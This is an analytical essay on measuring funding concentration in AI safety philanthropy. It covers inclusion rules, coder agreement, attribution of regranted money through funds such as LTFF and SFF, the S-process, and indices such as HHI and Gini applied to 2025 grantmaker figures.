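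AI-related biosecurity grants are easy to count inconsistently. If a compiler follows funders' labels, the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity grants enter the total while Coefficient Giving's stay out, and the largest donor's share falls only because the labels differ. This could matter soon, since Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Counting all biosecurity grants from every funder would probably raise Good Ventures' share, because Coefficient Giving has a whole fund for biosecurity and SFF gave it only about $2.6 million in 2025. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced LTFF, takes a sensible middle position by supporting biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI.

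Securing model weights means preventing the theft of the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Thieves could use them to run the model without its developer's safeguards. Coefficient Giving names security as part of its AI work, and few other philanthropic funders do, so including these grants probably raises the top share. Including general cybersecurity, however, would bring in the OpenAI Foundation's grants and many others from outside the field.

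Research on digital minds concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Counting it lowers the share, probably by a little. Longview has a fund for this research, Macroscopic Ventures supports work on AI welfare, and the Transformative AI Fund expects digital sentience and similar topics to make up a small minority of its grants. Much of this work is about harm to AI systems rather than harm from them, which is a good reason to leave it out of a narrow total.

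Counting journalism grants as AI safety could raise or lower the largest donor's share, depending on who supplied the money and whom the compiler treats as the donor. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for mainstream and independent coverage of AI. If the largest donor financed most of it, counting it would raise that donor's share, but if the compiler treats Tarbell as a separate donor, the share would fall. Good reporting on AI may reduce risks, but newsrooms also cover AI for many other reasons, so it is hard to justify counting these grants as AI safety without knowing what each one is for.

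### A narrow and a broad total

Whoever compiles the data should write the inclusion rule before calculating any donor's share, because adjusting borderline cases is tempting after seeing the results. The rule should include a decision on each known hard case, as in the table below.

| Type of grant | Narrow total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| General support for an AI company | Leave out | Include if the funder's stated reason was safety |
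| Policy centres | Projects on severe risks from advanced AI | All work on AI policy |
| Talent and movement-building | Programmes specifically for AI safety | General programmes that name AI safety as a main aim |
| Biosecurity | Studies of how AI changes biological risks | Also defences against AI-assisted attacks |
| Security | Protecting model weights | Also defences against AI-driven cyberattacks |
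| Digital minds | Leave out | Include |
| Journalism | Leave out | Grants for reporting on AI risks |

These boundaries are reasonable, though other compilers may draw them differently. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with academic research on related topics, which a philanthropic total should include only where a donor has paid for it.

Two people should then independently apply the rule to the same sample of grants. Hiding the donors' names helps, since coders may have opinions about who is funding too much of the field. The sample should include all the large grants, because most of the money is in them. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, while the average was $1.67 million. A random sample of the smaller grants is enough to estimate the error among them.

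The simplest way to report agreement is the percentage of grants that both people sorted in the same way, but this can look better than it is. If 78% of grants are obvious inclusions, two people who each said "include" at random 78% of the time would still agree on about 66% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders each include 78 of 100 grants and make the same decision on 84, the observed agreement is 0.84 and the chance agreement is 0.78² + 0.22², or about 0.66. Kappa is then about 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is mediocre, so the coders should review the 16 disagreements, clarify the rule and try again on a new sample. They should also report how much money the disagreements involve, since one dispute over a $30 million grant matters more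 than fifteen over grants of $25,000.

The last step is to calculate the share for both totals. In this hypothetical field, donor A is the largest funder.

| Category | Donor A ($m) | Other donors ($m) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research and governance | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| General talent and movement-building | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Other AI policy work | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Digital minds | 0 | 5 | 0% |
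| **Narrow total (core only)** | **45** | **50** | **47%** |
| **Broad total (all four)** | **80** | **65** | **55%** |

Donor A supplies less than half of the narrow total and more than half of the broad one. Almost all of the difference comes from grants for talent and movement-building, so which figure is more trustworthy depends on whether those grants should count as AI safety funding.

A compiler could report a share outside the range given by the two totals. Adding only digital minds to the core gives donor A a 45% share, and adding only talent and movement-building gives it 58%. Because each choice is defensible, a compiler should also publish the amounts by category so that readers can recalculate the share with the categories they accept.

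## Tracing regranted money back to its original donor

Adding up funders' grants can count the same money twice when one funder gives to another. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $3.1 million in 2023, and a total of both funders' grants counts that money when Open Philanthropy gives it to the LTFF and again when the LTFF grants it out.

### Double counting and misattribution

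Regranted money can introduce two errors that need separate corrections. Double counting makes the field total too high, and misattribution, which means crediting an intermediary with money someone else supplied, makes the original donor's total too low.

Suppose donor A gives $40 million directly to projects and $10 million to a pooled fund. Other donors together give the same amounts, and the fund grants out all $20 million. Projects receive $100 million, half of it from A.

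| Method | A's total ($m) | Field total ($m) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count A's gift to the fund and all the fund's grants | 50 | 110 | 45% |
| Remove A's gift to the fund | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Keep A's gift but leave out the fund's grants | 50 | 90 | 56% |
| Credit half of the fund's grants to A | 50 | 100 | 50% |

McAleese used the method in the second row, subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and counting LTFF as a separate funder. This gives the correct field total but makes A's share less accurate than double counting did. This always happens because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes the fraction smaller. The correction is fine for estimating how much money the field has, which was McAleese's purpose, but not for estimating how much of it came from one donor.

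Leaving out the intermediary, as in the third row, also omits the money from its other donors. *Funding diversification for mid large EA organizations* leaves GiveWell out of a tally, mainly because many of GiveWell's donors are outside the effective altruism movement. It also raises the possibility that including both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which funds GiveWell, would count some money twice.

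### Look-through attribution

The method in the last row is *look-through attribution*, which credits an intermediary's grants to the donors who supplied its money. A donor's look-through total is

L = D + s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + …

where D is the donor's direct grants to final recipients, G₁ is the first intermediary's grants to final recipients, and s₁ is the donor's share of that intermediary's income. The field total is the sum of all grants to final recipients, so transfers between funders drop out of it.

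A final recipient is an organisation that spends the money on its own work. BlueDot Impact is partly a final recipient and partly an intermediary. It expects to grant out about $4 million in 2026, and an even third of its award from Coefficient Giving would give it about $8.5 million that year. Adding the two figures double counts at most $4 million, because BlueDot spends the rest on its own courses and staff.

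The formula assumes that money mixes evenly inside a fund, so a donor who supplies 40% of the income supplies 40% of every grant. This is an accounting convention, and it doesn't show what would have happened without a given donor. Linch (2023), one of LTFF's managers, explained in a fundraising appeal that an extra dollar from the public could previously have led Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it elsewhere. The formula counts a small donor in that position as paying for LTFF's grants, but the donation may have added to Open Philanthropy's budget for other projects.

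### LTFF in 2023

Linch puts Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF's funding in 2022 at 40%. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), gives about 45%. Open Philanthropy would account for between $1.7 million and $1.9 million of the $4.3 million in 2023 LTFF grants that McAleese counted as AI safety, if these shares applied to them.

But both shares are for the year before the grants, and are probably too low for 2023. The $3.1 million that LTFF received from Open Philanthropy was already in the mid-2023 version of McAleese's post, so it seems to predate a matching scheme that began around August, in which Open Philanthropy gave LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. An update to *EA Funds organisational update* reports that donors had used up the full match by 21 December.

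If all of the match arrived that year, Open Philanthropy gave LTFF about $6.6 million in 2023. Other donors had to give $1.75 million to unlock the match. They would have given about $0.8 million more if they contributed $120,000 a month from January to July, the rate EA Funds estimated from recent months. On these assumptions, Open Philanthropy supplied about 72% of LTFF's income and $3.1 million of its AI safety grants. The $3.1 million is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because LTFF probably spent some of the matched money in 2024.

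McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's own AI safety grants in 2023 at about $46 million. Look-through attribution raises that total by 4% to 7%. Adding back all the money he removed would overstate the total, because about a third of LTFF's grants were for other causes.

The effect is bigger in a total that includes general movement-building. LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, supports projects that build the effective altruism movement. Linch reports that the fund paid out $13 million in 2022 and got 84% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Treating it as an independent donor would credit it with about $11 million that came from Open Philanthropy.

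Open Philanthropy also paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds, which ran both funds. *EA Funds organisational update* puts those costs at around $700,000 a year across four funds. The simplest treatment is to count the portion that supported AI safety work as a direct grant to EA Funds and leave it out of the income shares.

### Chains and loops

Money can pass through several funds before anyone spends it. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, used donations from Jaan Tallinn to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with a grant of about $2 million. Someone who traced SFF's first grants back only one step would credit BERI instead of Tallinn. In a more recent chain, the Risks and Resilience Fund relies on LTFF, which sends money on to Lightcone Commons, where several funders split the cost of grants.

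Someone compiling the data can work through a simple chain of funds from the top down, finding each fund's mix of donors before moving to the next. This fails if money can loop between funds, because each fund's mix then depends on the others'. Lightcone Commons accepts funds as donors and doesn't restrict who can receive grants, so a loop could form there.

In the following hypothetical example, fund P gives to Q, Q gives to R and R gives to P.

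| $ million | Fund P | Fund Q | Fund R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From donor A | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| From other donors | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| From another fund | 4 (R) | 10 (P) | 10 (Q) |
| **Total income** | **20** | **20** | **20** |
| Passed to another fund | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Grants to final recipients | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| AI safety part of those grants | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Let p, q and r be the fractions of each fund's money that originally came from A. P received 55% of its income directly from A and 20% from R, and a fraction r of R's money was A's. The same reasoning for the other two funds gives three equations:

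p = 0.55 + 0.2r

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

r = 0.5q

Substituting the third equation into the first gives p = 0.55 + 0.1q. Putting that into the second gives q = 0.475 + 0.05q, so q = 0.475 / 0.95 = 0.5. Then p = 0.6 and r = 0.25.

A therefore supplied $6 million of P's AI safety grants, $5 million of Q's and $1 million of R's, which is $12 million out of $24 million, or 50%. Counting only A's direct gifts to each fund would give $7.5 million, or 31%.

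A's share of the final grants across all causes is $6 million + $5 million + $4 million, which equals the $15 million that A paid in, as it should if the algebra is right. The equations are needed because R spent most of its money on causes other than AI safety. If the funds had spent everything on AI safety, the compiler could have used the $15 million directly.

With more funds, the equations become s = b + Ws, where s lists the unknown shares, b lists the fraction of each fund's income that came directly from A, and W holds the fractions that came from each of the other funds. The solution is s = (I − W)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. A spreadsheet can also find the solution by starting with s = b and repeatedly replacing s with b + Ws until the numbers stop changing.

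### Known flows between funders

The main flows differ a lot in how much the public can see.

| Original source | Intermediary | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | LTFF | Share of income in 2022; terms of the 2023 match | How one two-year grant was divided between LTFF and its sister fund |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | SFF, 2026 main round | Each donor's amount for each recipient | Whether Moskovitz paid through Good Ventures |
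| Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others | Lightcone Commons | Tentative amounts for the first round | Names of two large donors |
| Donors to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | AISTOF, then Manifund | Grants on Manifund's platform | Each donor's share |
| Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact | Size and length of the grant | How much of it was for regranting |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for its 2026 main round is the best of these records. Its rows add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, of which $9 million depends on matching gifts from others. With this much detail, dividing each grant by the donors' shares of the fund's income is unnecessary and would make the result less accurate. Moskovitz supplied 46% of the round, but the list shows only Tallinn as a source for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Applying the 46%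 to METR's $2.2 million would credit Moskovitz with about $1 million that he didn't give.

Information about SFF's 2023 rounds was harder to find. The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn both funded the first round, according to *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), and both also funded the second. In a comment on *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023), Vipul Naik of the Donations List Website noted that the grants were not broken down by funder, but he thought he could work out the amounts by comparing SFF's list with the two funders' own lists.

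Those lists also create a risk of double counting. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, a copy of an SFF entry from the second round, shows $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $179,000 from Tallinn for the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts is also on the institute's *2023 Grants* page, so adding SFF's list to the institute's would probably count the $162,000 twice. Crediting all of SFF's grants to Tallinn would attribute the institute's money to him.

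New grantmakers can also look like new donors. In a review of changes in effective altruism funding in 2023, Ville and Jona found that four new grantmakers had committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million, but could not tell how much of it was additional. Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Tallinn, accounted for $5 million, more than half of the total. McAleese included Lightspeed's grants in his SFF total, so a separate row for Lightspeed would count them twice.

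Advance payments can also be counted twice. SFF's 2025 recommendations include $6.15 million that it had already distributed as early "speculation grants". On Lightcone Commons, some people can make grants immediately from a special budget. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first part of that allocation refills the budget instead of going to the project (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). A $10,000 advance followed by a $10,000 allocation is therefore one grant of $10,000.

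### Obstacles to tracing

Grants from donor-advised funds are harder to trace when several funders use the same host charity. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also pays some of Coefficient Giving's grants. An AI safety grant on the community foundation's tax return could therefore come from Tallinn, from Moskovitz and Tuna, or from someone else. Tax returns can also show the same money twice, first when a private foundation pays it into a donor-advised fund and again when the host charity pays it out.

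Fiscal sponsors, which are charities that receive money for projects without charitable status, cause a similar problem. Recommendations payable to BERI in SFF's 2026 main round total about $3.8 million, including matching pledges, but only $549,000 was for BERI's own general support. The rest was for six other entries on the list, including the Oxford China Policy Lab. A compiler should record the project as the recipient and the sponsor as a conduit.

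Bergal and colleagues report that 52 LTFF grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. These grants totaled $1.41 million, about 12% of what LTFF paid out from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund's stated total is therefore a better basis for look-through attribution than the sum of its public entries.

Funds don't always spend money in the year they receive it, so A's share should be calculated from the fund's opening balance plus the money it raises that year. If a fund starts the year with $5 million, 60% of it from A, and raises another $15 million, 20% of it from A, then A has supplied $6 million of the $20 million available, or 30%. Including the opening balance matters little for LTFF in mid-2023, when its reserves of just under $1 million covered about a month of grants. It matters far more for the Future of Life Institute, which received a very large cryptocurrency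 donation and can spend it over many years.

Gifts that cover several years or several funds also need to be divided among them. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records $7.78 million from Open Philanthropy over two years for LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund together. Counting all of it as one year's income for LTFF would greatly overstate the fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy.

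Donors' money does not mix evenly when some gifts are earmarked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) told applicants to expect Tallinn to fund most or all grants to for-profit companies. A compiler should assign earmarked gifts to their donors first and apply average shares only to the remaining money.

### Upper and lower bounds

When a donor's share of a fund is unknown, publishing a range is better than assuming the share is zero. If a fund's income is T, of which K is known to have come from the donor and U came from unknown sources, the donor's share is between K/T and (K + U)/T.

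Habryka published a tentative list of funders for Lightcone Commons' first round. It includes $10 million from Tallinn if others give as much, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million each from LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (the ARM Fund), at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and $300,000 from two named individuals. The total is about $24.3 million if the anonymous donors give only $5 million.

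| Assumption about the other money | Moskovitz's total ($m) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| None of it was originally his | 5 | 21% |
| All of LTFF's and the ARM Fund's money was his | 9 | 37% |
| The anonymous donors' money was his too | 14 | 58% |

The last row is a logical limit, but it is very unlikely because Moskovitz has little reason to appear on one list both by name and anonymously. The true figure is probably close to the one in the first row, because LTFF has many other donors.

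Earmarks can widen the range even when the income share is known. If Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of LTFF's income, its part of the fund's $6.67 million of grants in 2023 would be $2.67 million. The fund spent $2.37 million on causes other than AI safety. If Open Philanthropy's money went to those causes first, $0.3 million of it reached AI safety, and if it all went to AI safety, the figure is $2.67 million. If it was spread evenly across all grants, the figure is $1.7 million.

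The combined total for two funders can also be bounded when their overlap is unknown. The available estimates for 2025 are $10 million for AISTOF and $6 million for Manifund. The overlap can't exceed $6 million, so the two together contributed between $10 million and $16 million.

How much more work each gap deserves depends on its size relative to the field. The $9 million of uncertainty about Lightcone Commons is less than 1% of the total in a year when Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion. Knowing how much each donor contributed to the $60 million or more that Longview Philanthropy directed in 2025 would be far more useful than reconstructing LTFF's income perfectly.

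## Separating who owns the money from who chooses the grants

Look-through attribution shows who paid for a grant, but not who chose it. A field can have many donors but very few people deciding where their money goes, or one donor who relies on a dozen evaluators. A two-way table records both, with a row for each donor and a column for each grantmaker. The table below shows a hypothetical field, in millions of dollars.

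| Donor | Adviser P | Panel Q | Fund R | Donor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Grantmaker's total** | **70** | **20** | **10** | **100** |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, and each margin of the table has its own. If donor i gives rᵢ, grantmaker j directs cⱼ and the field total is T, then

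donor HHI = Σ (rᵢ / T)²

grantmaker HHI = Σ (cⱼ / T)²

The donor index is 0.24 and the grantmaker index is 0.54. Dividing 1 by each index gives the effective number of funders, which is 4.2 for donors and 1.9 for grantmakers. The field loses 40% of its money if donor A stops giving, while a mistake by grantmaker P about which research is promising can affect 70% of the money.

The grantmaker index also depends on whether each column represents an organisation or a person. If panel Q is five people who each direct $4 million independently, the effective number rises only from 1.9 to 2.0. If P's ten staff also each direct $7 million independently, it rises to 15. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, so by his estimate the effective number of individual grantmakers is at most 60.

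When an adviser's staff share a strategy, it is usually better to count the organisation as one grantmaker than to count each staff member separately. Berger wants to give staff lower in Coefficient Giving's hierarchy more autonomy and to speed up approval of lower-risk grants, but he also describes budget decisions in which more money for one fund means less for another. Its staff should therefore not be counted as ten or twenty independent grantmakers.

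### Coefficient Giving's other donors

Donors other than Good Ventures provided at least $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Berger's letter does not break that amount down by cause.

Much of the outside donors' money clearly went to causes other than AI safety. Forbes India names Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, among these donors. It reports that the outside donors helped start two funds of more than $100 million each, one against lead exposure and one for abundance and economic growth.

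Some outside money goes to AI safety through the individual donors that Coefficient Giving advises. Coefficient Giving invites enquiries from people who give at least $250,000 a year. If 20 donors each gave that minimum, they would add $5 million a year, though the real figure could be many times higher.

Coefficient Giving usually advises these donors on their independent giving instead of pooling their money. It says that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence, so right-of-centre groups benefit from funders known to be right-of-centre, and groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. The donors may also take advice from others or decide for themselves, so a compiler should put a grant in Coefficient Giving's column only if there is evidence that Coefficient Giving recommended it.

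Without a figure for how much outside money went to AI safety, Good Ventures' contribution can only be placed within a wide range. Assuming the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for AI safety in 2025 includes other donors' grants, Good Ventures supplied all of it if the outside money went entirely to other causes, and about $281 million if AI safety received the same proportion of outside money as everything else. Good Ventures supplied $151 million if all $200 million of outside money went to AI safety, but the lead and growth funds practically rule this out.

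Money from outside donors more than doubled in 2025, while total giving rose by a little over half. If this continues, Good Ventures' share of the field could fall even as Coefficient Giving's share rises. Reporting only one of those trends would mislead readers.

### How the S-process works

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had one donor and twelve evaluators, called recommenders. It divides their work using the S-process, short for "simulation process".

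The donor publishes his priorities and agrees on the recommenders. The recommenders enter their estimates for each applicant as a curve, which they revise over several meetings. The donor also enters his trust in each recommender as a curve, which shows how much he values letting that person direct another dollar.

Participants then take turns giving money to whichever opportunity they value most at that point, accounting for what others have already given (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

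In a simplified example, recommenders R and S each have $200,000 to allocate in slices of $100,000, and no applicant can use more than two slices. The numbers are the values each recommender puts on an applicant's first and second slices.

| Applicant | R's values | S's values | Average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 7 | 2, 1 | 6, 4 |
| Y | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 10, 7 | 5, 3.5 |

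R gives both slices to X, and S gives both to Z. Y gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both rate fairly highly. If they had spent the $400,000 according to their average values, Y would have received $200,000 and the others $100,000 each. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite them all.

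Now suppose the donor trusts R more and gives R three slices and S one. X still gets $200,000, but Y gets $100,000 and Z's funding falls by half to $100,000, even though no one has changed their opinion of Z.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, which gives some weight back to applicants like Y. The simulated recommender directed about 10% of the 2025 round.

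Three groups of recommenders, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls tracks, directed the other 90%. In SFF's 2025 figures, the Main Track's six recommenders directed $14.97 million, the Freedom Track's three directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's three directed $1.8 million. The Freedom Track directed 97% of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the Main Track directed $46,000. Money from one track reduces the value of the next dollar from another, so the Main Track's small share doesn't necessarily mean its recommenders disliked the institute.

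The effective number of donors in that round was 1. Counting each track and the simulated recommender as one grantmaker gives an effective number of 2.7. If the recommenders within each track directed equal amounts, and the simulated recommender's money is divided equally among all twelve people, the number rises to 9.6. SFF doesn't publish individual totals, so the effective number of individual recommenders lies between 2.7 and 9.6.

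Even 9.6 would overstate how independent the recommenders are, because Tallinn decides how much to trust each of them. The Freedom Track directed 17% of the money in 2024 and 41% in 2025, and Tallinn was the only donor both times. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from his trust in that track and how much from its recommenders' enthusiasm for the applicants.

Tallinn can also reject recommendations outright, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives funders the final say (*SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*). He can fund things outside the process too. One earlier announcement includes a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he made on his own, and $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants, a separate process, recommended.

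The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has sometimes had more than one donor. Its *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. When Moskovitz joined the main round in 2026, the effective number of donors rose from 1 to 2.0.

The recommended amounts from Moskovitz and Tallinn often differ sharply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list shows $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn for a project called Dovetail, but $243,000 from Moskovitz and $2.7 million from Tallinn for Oath Technologies. Both took part in the same round, so the gaps probably reflect different trust in the recommenders or different final adjustments. Donors evidently keep a good deal of control even when they share a pool of evaluators.

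### Pooled funds, advisers and regrantors

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled money from many donors. Small donors could choose whether to give, but a few managers chose the grants. Open Philanthropy provided 40% of LTFF's funding in 2022. If the rest came from a very large number of small donors, the donor HHI was about 0.16, equivalent to about six equal donors. When the same money is counted by grantmaker, it all falls under one organisation.

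The AI Safety Fund has a similar structure with much larger donors. Four AI companies and several philanthropists supply the money, and one fund selects the projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million. Someone using only that list would count one funder instead of several.

A detailed table needs at least two columns for Longview Philanthropy, one for its own funds, where its staff choose the grants, and one for private donors who can reject its advice. Outsiders don't know how much money belongs in each. Manifund's regrantors choose grants independently, so giving Manifund a single column makes grantmaking look more concentrated than it is.

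Grants to other grantmakers are also hard to classify. In 2024 SFF recommended $522,000 for Longview, $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $90,000 for Manifund. The grantmaker column should list the recipient if it regranted the money, because it made the final choice, and SFF's recommenders if the recipient spent the money on staff. All three entries are for general support, which could cover either use.

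Lightcone Commons, the newer platform that uses the S-process, could produce unusually good data on who chooses the grants. Donors can follow evaluators, bring their own or fund projects directly, and Lightcone Commons promises them full control with no advance commitment. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, so an evaluator who earned $40,000 in fees would have directed $2 million. If the platform published those payments, anyone could calculate how concentrated grantmaking is among its evaluators without seeing their curves.

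### A partial table for 2025

The table below illustrates the method with Coefficient Giving's $351 million, the $60 million that Longview directed, and the roughly $29 million of SFF's round that went to AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It assumes that a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI money came from outside donors, and that neither Good Ventures nor Tallinn gave through Longview.

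| Donor | Coefficient Giving ($m) | Longview ($m) | SFF ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 281 | 0 | 0 | 281 |
| Tallinn | 0 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Other donors | 70 | 60 | 0 | 130 |
| **Total** | **351** | **60** | **29** | **440** |

Good Ventures supplies 64% of this money, and Coefficient Giving chooses where 80% of it goes. The effective number of grantmakers is 1.5. The effective number of donors is 2.0 if the $130 million in the third row came from one person, and 2.4 if it came from a large number of people who each gave a small share.

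The assumption about outside money matters most. If none of it went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share would also be 80%. Dividing SFF's column among its recommenders barely changes the grantmaker index, since SFF directs only 7% of the total. Finding out from Coefficient Giving how much outside money went to AI safety would therefore improve the table more than a complete record of SFF recommenders' choices.

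### Vetoes

A grantmaker doesn't necessarily control where the money goes, because the donor can decline a grant that the grantmaker favours. Good Ventures sometimes does this, and in 2024 it withdrew from some areas entirely. But Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants, so most Good Ventures grants need approval from both organisations, and a project that Coefficient Giving rejects has little chance of getting the couple's money.

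Neither margin of the table records refusals, and a refusal can make a donor look less powerful. In the hypothetical field at the start, suppose P recommends that A fund another $10 million of grants. If A funds them all, its share rises from 40% to 45%. If A refuses and C pays for $4 million of them, A's share falls to 38%, even though A's refusal stopped the other $6 million.

An adviser could fill this gap by publishing the total value of the recommendations that each donor declined and the amount that other donors later funded. These figures would still omit grants that the adviser never investigated because it expected the donor to refuse. Such grants are hard to count, and they may matter more than the recommendations that donors declined, since an adviser that knows a donor's limits has little reason to keep recommending grants outside them.

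### Grouping donors by the source of their wealth

Donors who choose grants separately may still depend on the same companies for their money. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, which Forbes India put at $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), who was a recommender in SFF's 2026 round, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders but does not give the size of his stake.

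More donors with the same exposure may be coming. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to free up a lot of money as they became able to sell their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of funding to two stock market listings. A thousand new donors from these companies would make funding look much less concentrated on the donor index, but a fall in two share prices could hurt most of them at once.

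A third grouping can measure this common exposure. The crudest version puts every donor who owns shares in a company into one group and adds up their giving. It treats a donor with 2% of their wealth in the company the same as one with all of it there, so a weighted version is better:

exposure to company k = Σ wᵢaᵢₖ

where wᵢ is donor i's share of the field's funding and aᵢₖ is the fraction of that donor's wealth in company k. Suppose three donors supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the funding and have 2%, 50% and 100% of their wealth in one company. All of the funding comes from shareholders, but the weighted exposure is only 26%. If the share price halves and giving falls in proportion to wealth, the field loses about 13% of its funding.

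The first donor's 2% is close to the figure for Moskovitz and Tuna. Forbes India estimated that they had about $11 billion in personal wealth and $10 billion in Good Ventures, so their $500 million Anthropic stake was a little over 2% of the total. At that valuation, losing the stake would not have endangered their giving. The percentage changes with Anthropic's value and leaves out their other technology shares, which might fall at the same time.

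Donors should be classified by what they own rather than where they work. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made most of his fortune from hundreds of startup investments, not from OpenAI shares. Donors can also reduce their exposure to a company by selling its shares and keeping the proceeds in a foundation or donor-advised fund. A later fall in the share price would not reduce that money, even though it came from the company.

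Donors who invest in the same company don't necessarily agree on which grants to make. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both backed Anthropic, but they gave very different amounts to Dovetail and Oath Technologies. A critic could reasonably worry that shareholders have a shared interest in avoiding work that would hurt the company, and Tuna said one reason for moving the Anthropic stake was to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. But SFF's 2026 list names both men as funders of PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, and Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on training runs. To find out whether donors think alike, a compiler would have to compare the grants they make and refuse.

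## Computing the concentration figures

A spreadsheet can compute any concentration index in a few minutes from a list of funders and the amount each gave. Choosing an index takes more thought, because the indices measure different aspects of concentration and can move in opposite directions when the data change.

The example here is the 2025 column of Manifund's bulletin as it stood in mid-2026.

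| Grantmaker | 2025 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72.2% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.8% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6.3% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.4% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 10 | 1.8% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 3 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **554** | **100%** |

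The rows are grantmakers rather than donors, some of them overlap, and several amounts are partly guesses. If a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI money came from donors other than Good Ventures, as in the partial table for 2025 above, Good Ventures' share of this total would be 58%.

### Six indices

In the formulas below, s₁ is the largest funder's share of the total, s₂ is the second largest, and so on, with all shares written as fractions. For the Gini coefficient, n is the number of funders, xᵢ is the amount funder i gave, and x̄ is the average amount.

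| Index | Formula | Question it answers | 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 (top share) | s₁ | How much of the money comes from the largest funder? | 72% |
| CR4 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ | How much comes from the four largest? | 95% |
| HHI | Σ sᵢ² | How likely is it that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder? | 0.541 |
| Effective number | 1 / HHI | How many equal funders would give the same HHI? | 1.8 |
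| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ | How hard is it to guess which funder a random dollar came from? | 1.03 |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|xᵢ − xⱼ\| / (2n²x̄) | How unequal are the amounts that the listed funders gave? | 0.71 |

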